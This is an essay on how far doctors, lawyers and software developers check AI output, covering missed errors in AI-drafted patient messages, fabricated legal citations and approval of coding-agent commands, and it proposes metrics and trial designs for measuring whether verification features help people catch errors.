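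These drawbacks are a good reason not to force a check on every answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing a check only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly recommends adding friction, such as an extra click, at critical decision points. An AI assistant that pays bills could ask for a reason only when the bank details have changed or the amount is unusually large. People would then see the question rarely enough to take it seriously. But the assistant would have to recognise the risky payments, and any it missed would go through without a check.

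## Do professionals check when errors are costly?

Professionals often miss AI errors, even when a mistake could harm a patient or end a lawyer's career. Expertise reduces overreliance but doesn't eliminate it, and a formal duty to review the output ensures only that someone approves it. If the cost-benefit account is right, doctors, lawyers and software developers should check more than most people do, because their errors have worse consequences and they know what to look for.

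Errors are easier to find in some of these fields than in others. A developer can run a program and a lawyer can look up a case, but a doctor may not learn that advice was wrong until a patient has followed it. Few studies vary the consequences of an error for the person checking, so most of the evidence shows how well professionals check but not how much worse they would do with nothing at stake.

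### Medicine

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply to a patient, which the doctor can send, edit or replace. The doctor's review is the last check before the patient reads the message.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested the safeguard in a simulation with 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a serious error. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated COVID-19 vaccine guidance, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

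PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the four errors in AI-generated drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without edits, but at least 65% missed each error. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the text and left the error in.

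No real patient was at risk, and doctors might be more careful with people whose history they know. But they may have less time in a real clinic. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many correct drafts made the doctors less vigilant. If so, a more accurate AI could lead doctors to miss a larger share of its errors.

The doctors might also have made some of these mistakes without AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this in 260 consultations between thirteen family doctors in Spain and virtual patients. In some consultations, an AI assistant suggested diagnoses as they talked. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The difference could be chance, and many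 of the mistakes that looked like overreliance were ones doctors also made on their own.

The assistant also helped doctors make the right diagnosis. They listed up to three diagnoses, and the right one was on the list in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes it.

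#### Review in real clinics

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed logs from 75 clinicians at a large New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the replies an AI drafted for them. They may have disliked the tone of the others or found it quicker to write a short reply, so the low figure doesn't show that they were checking for errors. The AI also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which gave clinicians more text to review.

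Careful review can easily use up the time that AI-drafted replies to patients save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per reply. A doctor who spent 30 seconds looking up the current vaccine guidance would lose more time than the draft had saved.

Even less is known about AI-written notes of consultations, which doctors are supposed to review before the notes enter the medical record. *From authoring to editing* points out that published studies of this software measure time and workload, not whether doctors catch errors in the notes or review them at all.

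#### Experience and AI training

Experienced doctors resist wrong advice better than beginners do, but still follow a lot of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

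Training in AI doesn't eliminate the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

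Doctors given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. These averages include the three cases for which both groups got sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

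In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on the average rating of three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

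This is encouraging evidence for second opinions from other models. But the trial tested both cues together, and the overall score doesn't show whether doctors rejected more bad advice, made better use of good advice, or both.

#### When the doctor decides first

In one trial in real clinics, the bigger problem was that clinicians didn't follow good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* tested software that reviewed what clinicians documented and raised a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful. An expert panel examined 1,000 of these alerts and rated the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8%.

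Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their decisions clinically unjustified in 71.6% of cases, although the clinicians may have known things about the patients that weren't in the records.

The order of work may explain why this result differs so much from that of the simulation with drafted messages. The clinicians had already reached a view when they saw the AI's objection, whereas the doctors reviewing drafts saw the AI's version first.

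#### Liability

Fear of a lawsuit could encourage doctors to accept AI advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable if the doctors had rejected an AI's recommendation. If jurors in real trials think the same way, a doctor who is unsure about the advice may feel safer following it than questioning it.

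### Law

Lawyers have a clearer incentive to check, because courts punish them for citing cases that don't exist but have no reason to punish them for ignoring a chatbot. Some courts also specify what lawyers must check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one US state's court rules that requires lawyers to verify that the authorities cited in their filings "exist and are accurately cited".

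Lawyers can check whether a case exists with a quick search of a legal database, and failing to check can be very expensive. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a court that ordered one lawyer to pay the other side more than $55,000 for the time it spent dealing with AI fabrications. The court also recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

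If searching for a citation takes a minute of a lawyer's time, worth $5, the search is worthwhile if at least one in 11,000 unchecked citations leads to a $55,000 penalty, or one in 200 leads to a $1,000 penalty. Lawyers who skip the search are therefore probably not making a sensible trade-off, unless they greatly underestimate how often AI invents cases or don't expect anyone to notice.

#### What the count of court cases can show

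Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, usually fake citations. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The total was about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so the count tripled in less than ten months.

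Many of these cases don't involve professionals. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. These 582 decisions are about 39% of the US total. People representing themselves probably account for most of the rest.

The count proves that invented citations get past lawyers who have a duty to check, but it doesn't show how often, because the database doesn't record how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The 361 decisions in 2026 would represent a rate of 0.36% if they came from 100,000 such filings, or 0.036% if they came from a million.

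The count of failures is also incomplete. Charlotin notes that the database doesn't track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings. Invented cases that nobody notices, or that lawyers remove before filing, won't appear in it.

For the same reason, the rapid growth doesn't prove that lawyers have become more careless. More lawyers may be using AI, and judges and opposing lawyers may have learned to look for fake cases. But Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, points out that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

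#### Real cases that don't support the argument

Looking up a case shows that it exists, but not that it supports the lawyer's argument. Charlotin's database also includes false quotes from real cases, misrepresentations of what a court decided, and cases that a later court had overturned. To catch these errors, a lawyer has to read the decision and check whether it still stands. Ordinary AI citations have the same problem, since a cited page can exist without supporting the claim.

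Specialist research tools search real legal databases, which may make lawyers less inclined to check their answers. A lawyer who assumes that the tool has already verified its citations has little reason to open them. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such tools, though they have probably improved since then.

### Software

Software developers can run AI-written code to see whether it works, and many companies also require a colleague to review it. The developer submits the proposed changes, called a pull request, and the reviewer can comment on them, ask for corrections or approve them.

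He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that told its developers to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
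| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers submitted about three times as many pull requests as before, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

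Reviewers often approve changes without comment. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites research in which 64.7% of pull requests received no comments. A reviewer who leaves no comment may still have read the change and found nothing wrong.

When people did review AI-written changes, the time from the first human review to the final merge was about 20% longer than for other changes of similar size, and reviewers wrote about 9% more comments.

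He and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the reviewers caught. They found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign of extra bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures wouldn't detect bugs that nobody had noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

#### Careful with code, less careful with commands

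Developers increasingly use coding agents, AI systems that write code and carry out actions such as deleting files or installing software. Many agents ask for permission before they act, so developers have both the actions and the finished code to review.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. About half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. But 61% of these careful reviewers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

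The survey contains one of the few comparisons between people who face higher and lower stakes. Sixty-five of the developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers check more closely either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review.

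These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, and conscientious people may be more willing to admit lapses. Still, the results don't support the idea that developers review more closely when the stakes are higher. The volume of work may be part of the reason, since 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with AI-written code. Half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

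#### Who catches a dangerous command?

Anthropic tested permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. On its own, this figure is weak evidence of how carefully users read the prompts, because someone who checked perfectly would approve 99.9% of them if only one command in a thousand were dangerous.

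The better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline matters for people who use agents all day. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

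An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It would have allowed only six of the 143 commands that testers rejected, so human review added almost nothing to what the classifier caught.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the experiment. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers' 13.6%, they would miss most of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

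People engage much more with an agent's plans than with its permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve. Some of these users probably changed their minds or had different tastes, but plans also appear less often than permission prompts and give users something specific to disagree with.

#### Supervision changes with experience

The Decoder reports that in about 20% of sessions, new Claude Code users let the coding agent act without approval for each step, and that this share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, though The Decoder describes the increase as small.

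This change could be sensible, because someone who doesn't have to answer dozens of routine prompts has more attention for the agent's overall direction. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task. But interrupting works only if the person notices the problem in time, and it can't undo an action such as publishing a password. The usage data don't show how many errors people miss under either kind of supervision.

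#### Do people question polished work less?

Finished-looking work may also discourage checking. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its Claude chatbot from one week in January 2026. About 12% produced an "artifact", such as code, a document or an app. In these conversations, users gave the AI more direction and were, for example, 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the AI's reasoning.

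The data cover Claude users in general, not just professionals, and they don't prove that polished output made people less critical. Someone who asks for an app can test it outside the chat, and factual accuracy matters less for a web page's layout than for a legal memo. Anthropic saw only what people typed, so it would have missed developers running the code and reading the changes, the two checks they rely on most.

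### Running code, looking up a case and judging advice

Ease of checking doesn't fully explain whether professionals catch errors. Lawyers sometimes cite invented cases, even though it is easy to check whether a case exists. Medical answers are harder to check, but the evidence doesn't allow a direct comparison of error rates. It suggests that checking tends to fail at a different step in each field.

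When a fake citation appears in a legal filing, usually nobody has looked it up, because a search of a legal database would almost certainly show that the case doesn't exist. Even with heavier penalties, lawyers must still remember and decide to check, whereas software can check every time. Charlotin has built a tool that checks references, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, consider whether courts could also use software to check them. A person would still have to judge whether each real case supports the argument.

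Running code is a quick test, but it finds only the errors that cause a visible failure or that someone has written a test for. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 38% of developers said they relied on automated tests when reviewing an agent's code. Developers also can't safely run a command to find out whether it is dangerous. They therefore have to judge permission prompts without a quick test, dozens of times a day, and it's not surprising that people stop reading them.

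Doctors often don't notice that a statement needs checking, even when the check would be easy, because a fluent draft gives them no reason to doubt it. At least 65% of the doctors missed each of two errors in the simulated messages, the misspelled medicine and the outdated vaccine guidance, though they could have looked up either one in a minute.

Software could compare medicine names and vaccine guidance with current references before the doctor sees the draft. The check that would have helped the child with ketoacidosis would be much harder to automate, because the doctor had to recognise a dangerous illness in the parent's description and notice that the draft didn't mention it. Anthropic asked 129 people in its training programme how they check AI work, and they said they usually compare it with something external. For a missing diagnosis, the most useful comparison may be the doctor's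 own view of the case, formed before reading the draft.

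## How can real benefit be measured?

A verification feature benefits people if they act on fewer wrong answers, without rejecting too many right ones or losing more time to checking than they would have lost to the errors. Companies usually measure something easier, such as how many people click on the feature, like it or trust the product, because they can collect those numbers without knowing which answers were wrong.

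### Why satisfaction, trust and average accuracy mislead

People sometimes give the highest ratings to the evidence that least helps them catch errors. The experiment by Irons and colleagues compared a full article, three passages and a model's explanation. Participants rated the explanations as most useful (4.5 out of 5, against 4.3 for passages and 4.1 for the article), though only the difference between explanations and the article was statistically significant. Yet people with explanations missed by far the most errors. People who miss an error think the answer is right, so they can't take the error into account when they rate a feature. Conversely, people in the meal experiment gave slightly lower ratings to the forcing designs that reduced overreliance.

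Hardly anyone uses feedback buttons, which also limits their value as a measure. On the research assistant Asta, people gave a thumbs up or down to fewer than 2% of reports, so Haddad and colleagues relied mainly on clicks. But people can click for many reasons besides checking, and they may keep using a tool whose mistakes they haven't noticed.

Trust partly predicts what people do. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a weaker correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings explained only about 18% of the variation. Trust wouldn't measure benefit even if it predicted behavior perfectly, because following advice helps only when the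 advice is right.

Measures of behaviour can have the same flaw. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the "agreement fraction" as the number of decisions that match the AI's divided by all decisions. If a new feature raises it from 70% to 80%, people may be accepting more right answers, more wrong ones or both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. Eight reported the agreement fraction, and 16 reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, which was the most common measure.

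Average accuracy takes account of which answers were right, but when most answers are right, it barely reflects how well people catch errors. If 5% of answers are wrong, someone who accepts everything scores 95%, while someone who catches 40% of the errors and rejects no right answers scores 97%.

An average can rise while people get no better at detecting errors. In two comparisons in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of cases in which people relied on it appropriately, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But people rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

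### Working out how many errors people caught

Researchers often publish only average accuracy and the share of answers people accepted. If the share of wrong answers is also known, simple algebra gives the error detection rate. Let

- *w* be the share of answers that are wrong,
- *A* be the share of answers people accept,
- *C* be the share of judgments that are correct,
- *D* be the error detection rate, and
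- *F* be the share of right answers that people wrongly reject.

People accept the right answers they don't wrongly reject, plus the errors they miss:

A = (1 − w)(1 − F) + w(1 − D)

Their correct judgments are the right answers they accept, plus the errors they catch:

C = (1 − w)(1 − F) + wD

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the right answers:

C − A = w(2D − 1), so D = ½ + (C − A) ÷ 2w

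In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, 30% of the answers were wrong, so 2w is 0.6. The published averages give:

- *Full PDF:* ½ + (0.857 − 0.715) ÷ 0.6 = 0.74
- *Three passages:* ½ + (0.831 − 0.647) ÷ 0.6 = 0.81
- *Model's explanation:* ½ + (0.808 − 0.865) ÷ 0.6 = 0.40

Accuracy differed by only five percentage points between the best and worst groups, but people with passages caught twice as many errors as people with explanations.

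These rates are approximate. The share of wrong answers was 30% on average, and the researchers dropped some responses, so the exact share may have differed between groups. If it was anywhere from 28% to 33%, each rate would change by less than three points.

Irons and colleagues show the detection rates in a chart and report statistical tests that match this calculation well. The explanation group did significantly worse than the PDF group, by 1.18 standard deviations, and worse than the passage group, by 1.78. The estimated gaps of 33 and 40 points fit these results if the standard deviation of detection rates between people was about 23 to 28 points, which is plausible because each person saw only four or five errors.

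### Measures that separate right answers from wrong ones

A useful evaluation reports at least two rates:

Error detection rate = wrong answers rejected or repaired ÷ all wrong answers shown

Wrongful rejection rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers shown

The second rate, *F*, measures under-reliance. For the same experiment, it can be found by adding the equations for *A* and *C*: *F* = 1 − (*A* + *C* − *w*) ÷ [2(1 − *w*)]. It was about 9% with the PDF, 16% with passages and 2% with explanations.

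Both rates matter because anyone can catch every error by rejecting every answer. Signal detection theory combines the rates into two measures. Sensitivity is how well a person tells wrong answers from right ones, and bias is their general tendency to accept or reject answers.

Sensitivity = z(error detection rate) − z(wrongful rejection rate)

Bias = −½ × [z(error detection rate) + z(wrongful rejection rate)]

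The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity is zero for someone who guesses. With this formula, a positive bias means a person leans towards accepting.

Time matters as well. If *t* is the average time per answer, then

Time per error caught = total checking time ÷ errors caught = t ÷ (w × D)

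| Estimate from the averages of Irons and colleagues | Full PDF | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Bias towards accepting | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Time per error caught | 3.5 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The three groups had similar sensitivity, so the explanations may have done most of their harm by making people more willing to accept answers in general. If so, telling people how often the AI is wrong might undo some of that harm. If the explanations had mainly lowered sensitivity, people would have needed better evidence.

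This reading is tentative because the explanation group rejected so few right answers that a small change in the estimated share of wrong answers would change its sensitivity a lot. If 28% of its answers were wrong instead of 30%, its sensitivity would be about 1.6.

In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, shading doubtful words red seems to have had a similar but smaller effect. Calculated from their agreement rates, sensitivity was about 0.9 without shading and 1.0 with it, while the bias towards accepting rose from 0.5 to 0.7.

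People spent few seconds per answer when they used explanations, but they caught so few errors that the time per error caught was as long as with the full PDF. These times are rough because Irons and colleagues timed only correct judgments. Time per error caught should always be reported with the detection rate, because a short time can also mean that people caught only the obvious errors.

The wrongful rejection rate matters more as the AI improves. If people had behaved the same way with only 5% of answers wrong, the explanation group would have had the highest accuracy, at 95%, but only matched someone who accepted every answer unread. The PDF group would have scored 90% and the passage group 84%.

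### Did the advice change anyone's mind?

A person who accepts a right answer may have judged it well, or may simply have believed the same thing already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these cases by asking people to answer first, then showing the AI's advice and letting them revise. They then calculate two ratios:

Relative AI reliance = cases where a person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

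Relative self-reliance = cases where a person kept a right answer despite wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose someone takes a quiz with help from an AI. On 20 questions, her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. She switches to the AI's answer on 15 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. On another ten, she is right and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer on four of them, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. She usually accepts the AI's corrections when she is wrong, but she gives up her own correct answers too easily.

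Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of them saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 39% with highlights and 30% without, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 69% with highlights and 72% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust was almost identical in the two groups (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), so a trust survey would not have shown any improvement.

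The ratios have a serious gap as measures of verification features because they leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's, including those where both are wrong. Suppose someone believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the AI gives the same answer, and the person then learns from a linked page that both are wrong. Source links are meant to help in this way, but neither ratio counts it. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because they see them as collaboration rather than reliance. The error detection rate includes them.

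Asking people for a first answer also changes the behaviour researchers want to measure, because it is a form of cognitive forcing. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used this kind of procedure. People using a chatbot at home rarely write down their own answer first, so these experiments may underestimate how often people accept wrong answers in everyday use.

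### Planting errors

To calculate a detection rate, researchers must know which answers are wrong, so they often place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the material. Irons and colleagues had to do this because all 15 answers their model originally extracted were right. They edited the wrong answers to match the format and detail of the right ones, so participants couldn't spot them by style.

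Seeded errors can still differ from real ones. In the wrong summary of the capercaillie article, both numbers were false, so a reader who checked either one would have found a problem. A real AI summary might get only one number wrong.

Researchers can make the errors in a study more realistic by collecting mistakes that a model has actually made, as Villavicencio and colleagues did for their medical questions. But half of the answers in their study were wrong, far more than people would see in normal use.

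An experiment needs fewer answers when the error rate is high, but frequent errors may also keep people more alert. At a 2% error rate, a participant who judges 15 answers would usually see no errors, and 1,000 answers would contain only about 20. Short experiments therefore can't easily reproduce the conditions under which people stop paying attention. A company can reproduce them more closely by deliberately adding a few errors over weeks of ordinary work, provided it stops them before they reach a customer or patient.

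### When people must use a feature and when they may

An experiment can show that evidence helps people who read it without showing that it will help once a product is released. Irons and colleagues excluded a participant's judgments on an article if the participant never opened the PDF, or opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. They replaced participants whose judgments were excluded for two or more of the three articles. This was sensible for comparing the forms of evidence, but most users of a real product may never open any of them.

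The number of errors people catch when checking is optional depends on four things:

Errors caught = answers × share wrong × uptake × detection rate per check

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. People check 5% of the answers, and each check of a wrong answer has an 80% chance of catching the error. If they are no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones, they will check five of the errors and catch four.

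| Change | Answers checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4 |
| Uptake doubles to 10% | 100 | 8 |
| Every check of a wrong answer catches the error | 50 | 5 |

Doubling uptake catches four more errors and perfecting the evidence catches one more, so when few people check, a company should usually look first at why they don't. With a signal that made people twice as likely to check wrong answers and slightly less likely to check right ones, it could also catch eight errors without any extra checks.

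Requiring the check raises uptake to 100%, but people may then rush. Suppose they spend 20 seconds on each check and catch 20% of the errors. That would be 20 errors, five times as many as with the optional check, but the checks would take more than five and a half hours. If each of the 50 optional checks took a minute, people would spend 12.5 minutes per error caught, compared with nearly 17 minutes for the required checks.

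Researchers should therefore state whether a trial measures what a feature can do when people use it, or what it does when people are free to ignore it. Required and optional checks are different products, and each needs its own test.

### Why comparing clickers with non-clickers misleads

Suppose a company adds a "check this answer" button and finds that people who click it catch 60% of errors, compared with 20% for people who don't. The button could still have no effect, if the only people who click it are careful readers who would have caught 60% without it.

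Random assignment solves this problem. The company gives the button to a randomly chosen half of its users, then compares everyone who got it, including those who never clicked it, with everyone who didn't. Both groups would contain about the same share of careful readers, so if the button did nothing, both would catch about 28% of errors. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It counts patients in the group they were assigned to, even if they never took the pills.

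When few people click the button, this method correctly gives a small estimate. If 5% use it and it raises their detection rate by 30 percentage points, the rate for the whole group rises by only 1.5 points. Detecting that change reliably would take roughly 15,000 wrong answers in each group, even if every judgment were independent. That is feasible for a company with millions of users but not for a laboratory study.

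If the button has no effect on people who ignore it, dividing the 1.5 points by the 5% who clicked gives the average gain for people who use it, which is 30 points. That assumption is risky for verification features, because source links can reassure people who never open them. If the button made everyone else slightly more trusting, the overall result would include any harm this caused, but the division would wrongly attribute that harm to the people who clicked.

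Removing people after assignment can also bias the comparison. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 83 of their 275 recruits for failing screening or attention checks. This does little harm if the failures are unrelated to the display people saw. But if a confusing display makes more people fail, those who remain in that group will be unusually patient. Researchers can reduce the risk by screening people before assigning them and by reporting the results with everyone included.

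### Measuring the effort of checking

A feature that doesn't help people catch more errors can still be worthwhile if it makes checking easier. Researchers can measure cognitive load in several ways, but careless checking can look like easy checking on any of these measures.

| Method | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | How hard the task felt | People may find a task easy because they missed the difficult part |
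| Response time | How long each judgment took | A quick judgment may mean clear evidence or no checking |
| Second task | How much attention the main task leaves free | The extra task can disrupt the checking |
| Eye tracking | Where people look, for how long, and changes in pupil size | People can look at a sentence without understanding it |

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people reported almost the same workload with passages as with explanations, although they caught far more errors with passages. Feeling successful normally lowers a person's workload score on the NASA-TLX, so people who miss errors without realising it may report a lower workload.

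In a second-task test, people might check an answer while pressing a key whenever they hear a tone. If they respond to the tone more slowly with one design than another, that design probably takes up more of their attention. The test doesn't rely on memory or opinion, but it suits a laboratory better than an office.

Eye tracking is most useful for finding where a check failed. If someone misses an error and never looked at the relevant passage, the design should make the passage easier to notice. If they read it twice and still accepted the answer, the passage may be unclear. Pupils also widen with mental effort, but they respond to screen brightness, so researchers have to keep the lighting constant.

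For most products, a short questionnaire and response times from the logs are probably enough. Neither should count as evidence of benefit if the error detection rate falls.

### How much time people think they save

People can also be wrong about whether a tool makes them faster. The best-known evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Developers allowed to use AI could choose not to, so the trial measured the effect of having access to it.

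The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The developers misjudged how long the same task would have taken without AI, which they never got to see. They had reported the time for each task themselves, so the error wasn't simply a failure to notice how long they worked. People have to make the same guess to answer a survey question like "How much time did this feature save you?" Researchers get a better answer by randomly assigning whether the feature is available and comparing the recorded task times.

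The tools in that trial are out of date, and METR (2026) believes that developers had become faster with AI by early 2026. Its second experiment, which began in August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits needed 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

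METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

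In early 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast. They gave lower estimates of how much it increased the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because AI led them to do more tasks that were quick but not very important. Similarly, a verification feature that doubles the number of checks may have little value if most of the extra checks are on trivial claims.

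METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a newer pilot, didn't ask anyone to give up AI. It gave all participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 did in eight. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back tasks. However, the results compare only the two models and don't measure how much either helps. A company whose users already depend on source links could similarly test a new display against the current one.

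### A trial that would answer the question

Suppose an insurance company's staff use an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. The assistant links to the full policy, and the company wants to know whether showing the relevant clause would help staff catch more errors. It could run this trial for eight weeks:

- *Groups.* The company randomly assigns 360 employees to three equal groups. One keeps the link. Another also gets a button that shows the clause, which they can ignore. The third has to open the clause before sending a reply.
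- *Seeded errors.* Each employee handles about 400 real questions and 40 test questions that look the same. The AI's answers to 20 of the test questions contain mistakes that the assistant has made in the past. Staff know that some questions are tests, but not which ones, and no customer receives the replies.
- *Main measure.* The company compares error detection rates on the test questions, counting everyone in each group, including people who never open a clause.
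- *Other measures.* It records wrongful rejections on the other 20 test questions, how often people open the clause, and the time they spend on every question. Staff fill in the NASA-TLX in the first and last weeks. At the end, they estimate how many errors they caught and how much time the clause saved them, so that the company can compare these impressions with the records.
- *Real errors.* Experts check a random sample of the real replies, in case staff treat the test questions differently.

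The seeded errors would make up about 5% of each person's work, a more realistic share than in most experiments. Eight weeks is long enough to see whether people stop opening the clause, or start opening it without reading it, once doing so is no longer new.

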